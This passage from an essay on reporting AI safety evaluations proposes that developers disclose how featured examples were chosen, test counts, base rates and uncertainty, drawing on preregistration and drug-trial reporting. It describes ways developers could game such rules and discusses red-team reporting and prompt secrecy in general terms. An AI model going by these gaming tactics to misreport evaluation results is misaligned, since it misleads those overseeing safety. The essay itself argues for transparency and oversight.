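These counts are rough. The researchers chose the ten models by hand, partly because enough public information about them existed, so disclosure may be worse for other models. The paper's first table marks eight of the ten figures for 100 attempts as estimates, while its second marks only one. The paper treats the two labels as distinct, but readers will have trouble telling which numbers a developer actually published.

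### The announcement with the missing facts

The invented company announced "25% fewer harmful replies" and quoted one conversation. It could keep the story and add four things, namely how it chose the conversation, how many conversations it tested, how often the old version went wrong, and how much of the difference could be chance:

> Our retrained chatbot gives fewer harmful answers about painkillers. We ran the same 1,000 test conversations on the old and new versions and changed nothing else. The old version gave a harmful reply in 60 conversations and the new version in 45, a drop of 1.5 percentage points (95% interval: 0.7 to 2.3). The retraining fixed 15 conversations and made no others harmful. We picked the clearest of the 15 fixes as an example. The old version told a user to double the dose, and the new version refers them to a pharmacist.

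Disclosing how an example was selected takes fewer than 100 words. A company can still print its best case, because a selection rule doesn't have to be random. Readers who learn that the example is the clearest of 15 know how to discount it. Lindsey and colleagues made a similar disclosure about their attribution graphs.

The sentence about repaired and spoiled conversations has to stay, because the two totals alone don't show whether the drop was just chance. The company should add two sentences to cover what the four items leave out. One should disclose if the test conversations were harder than ordinary ones, and the other should report how often each version went wrong when the company ran the quoted conversation many times.

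A red team would also need to report the number of attempts per goal and the error rate of its judge, since either can change the attack success rate severalfold.

### Cost, secrecy, gaming and length

The rewritten announcement takes almost no extra work, because the company had all the numbers when it wrote the first version. Other parts of full reporting take more, since people have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts and repeated runs use computing time. The full Registered Report format may be too slow for a developer that releases a model every few months. Chambers and Tzavella acknowledge that the wait for the first review and the large samples many journals require could deter researchers. But a developer can date and file a plan in an afternoon without any reviewer. A small company that can't afford a proper test can also claim less, which is what the FTC told new advertisers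 to do if they had no data on typical results.

Chambers and Tzavella describe an easier variant for studies that are already finished. In results-blind review, the researchers know their results, but the reviewers decide on the paper before seeing them. Similarly, a developer could let an outside assessor choose which of its completed tests to feature in the system card, based only on descriptions of the tests. As in the journals, this wouldn't reveal whether the developer had already adjusted a test until it liked the outcome, but it would at least stop the developer from choosing which tests to feature by their results.

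Researchers have more reason to keep details secret in AI safety than in psychology. Others can copy a working attack to misuse a chatbot, and a published test can end up in the next model's training data. But most of the danger comes from publishing the prompts and replies. A developer can withhold those and still publish the number of attempts, how many succeeded and how it chose its example. Even these counts can occasionally help an attacker, for instance by showing that repeated attempts eventually work. The developer then has a reason to fix the weakness before publishing them.

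Withholding the prompts prevents outsiders from checking whether they were any good. Ulurmak and Kurban describe the same dilemma for benchmarks, where private questions leak less but are harder to audit, and public ones soon stop being useful tests. They suggest combining a fixed set of questions, so that results can be compared over time, with new ones that developers haven't seen. A trusted outside tester could also inspect the full material and confirm the counts.

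Secrecy need not prevent registration. Researchers can already register a plan under a temporary embargo. A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of its plan, which is a short code computed from the text. The code doesn't reveal a detailed plan, but anyone who later receives the plan can confirm that it produces the same code.

A developer could exploit this by filing ten secret plans, running ten tests, and revealing only the plan whose test went well. A registry would therefore have to show how many plans each developer had filed, and its operators would have to ask what happened to each one.

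Developers could game the other rules too. They could run a test privately, register it once they knew the result, and then run it again. They could write a plan so vague that any result would fit it, or fill the denominator with easy requests. Even precise plans can be ignored. In the antidepressant trials, the companies had filed such plans with the regulator, and 11 articles still featured something other than what was planned. Dishonesty is still possible under rules like these, but they make omissions detectable, which is useful only if people look for them and developers expect them to. To check the eight older drugs, Turner and colleagues had to get the files from colleagues who had requested them under freedom-of-information law.

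Readers need only the four basic facts next to each example. The settings, judging instructions and results for each conversation can go in an appendix. This addresses the complaint about readability, which has some merit for documents that run to hundreds of pages. Few people would finish a system card that fully described the test behind every example. The four facts should also appear in the summary and the press release. A rule that covered only the full paper would have allowed the antidepressant articles that reported a negative result in the text but success in the abstract.
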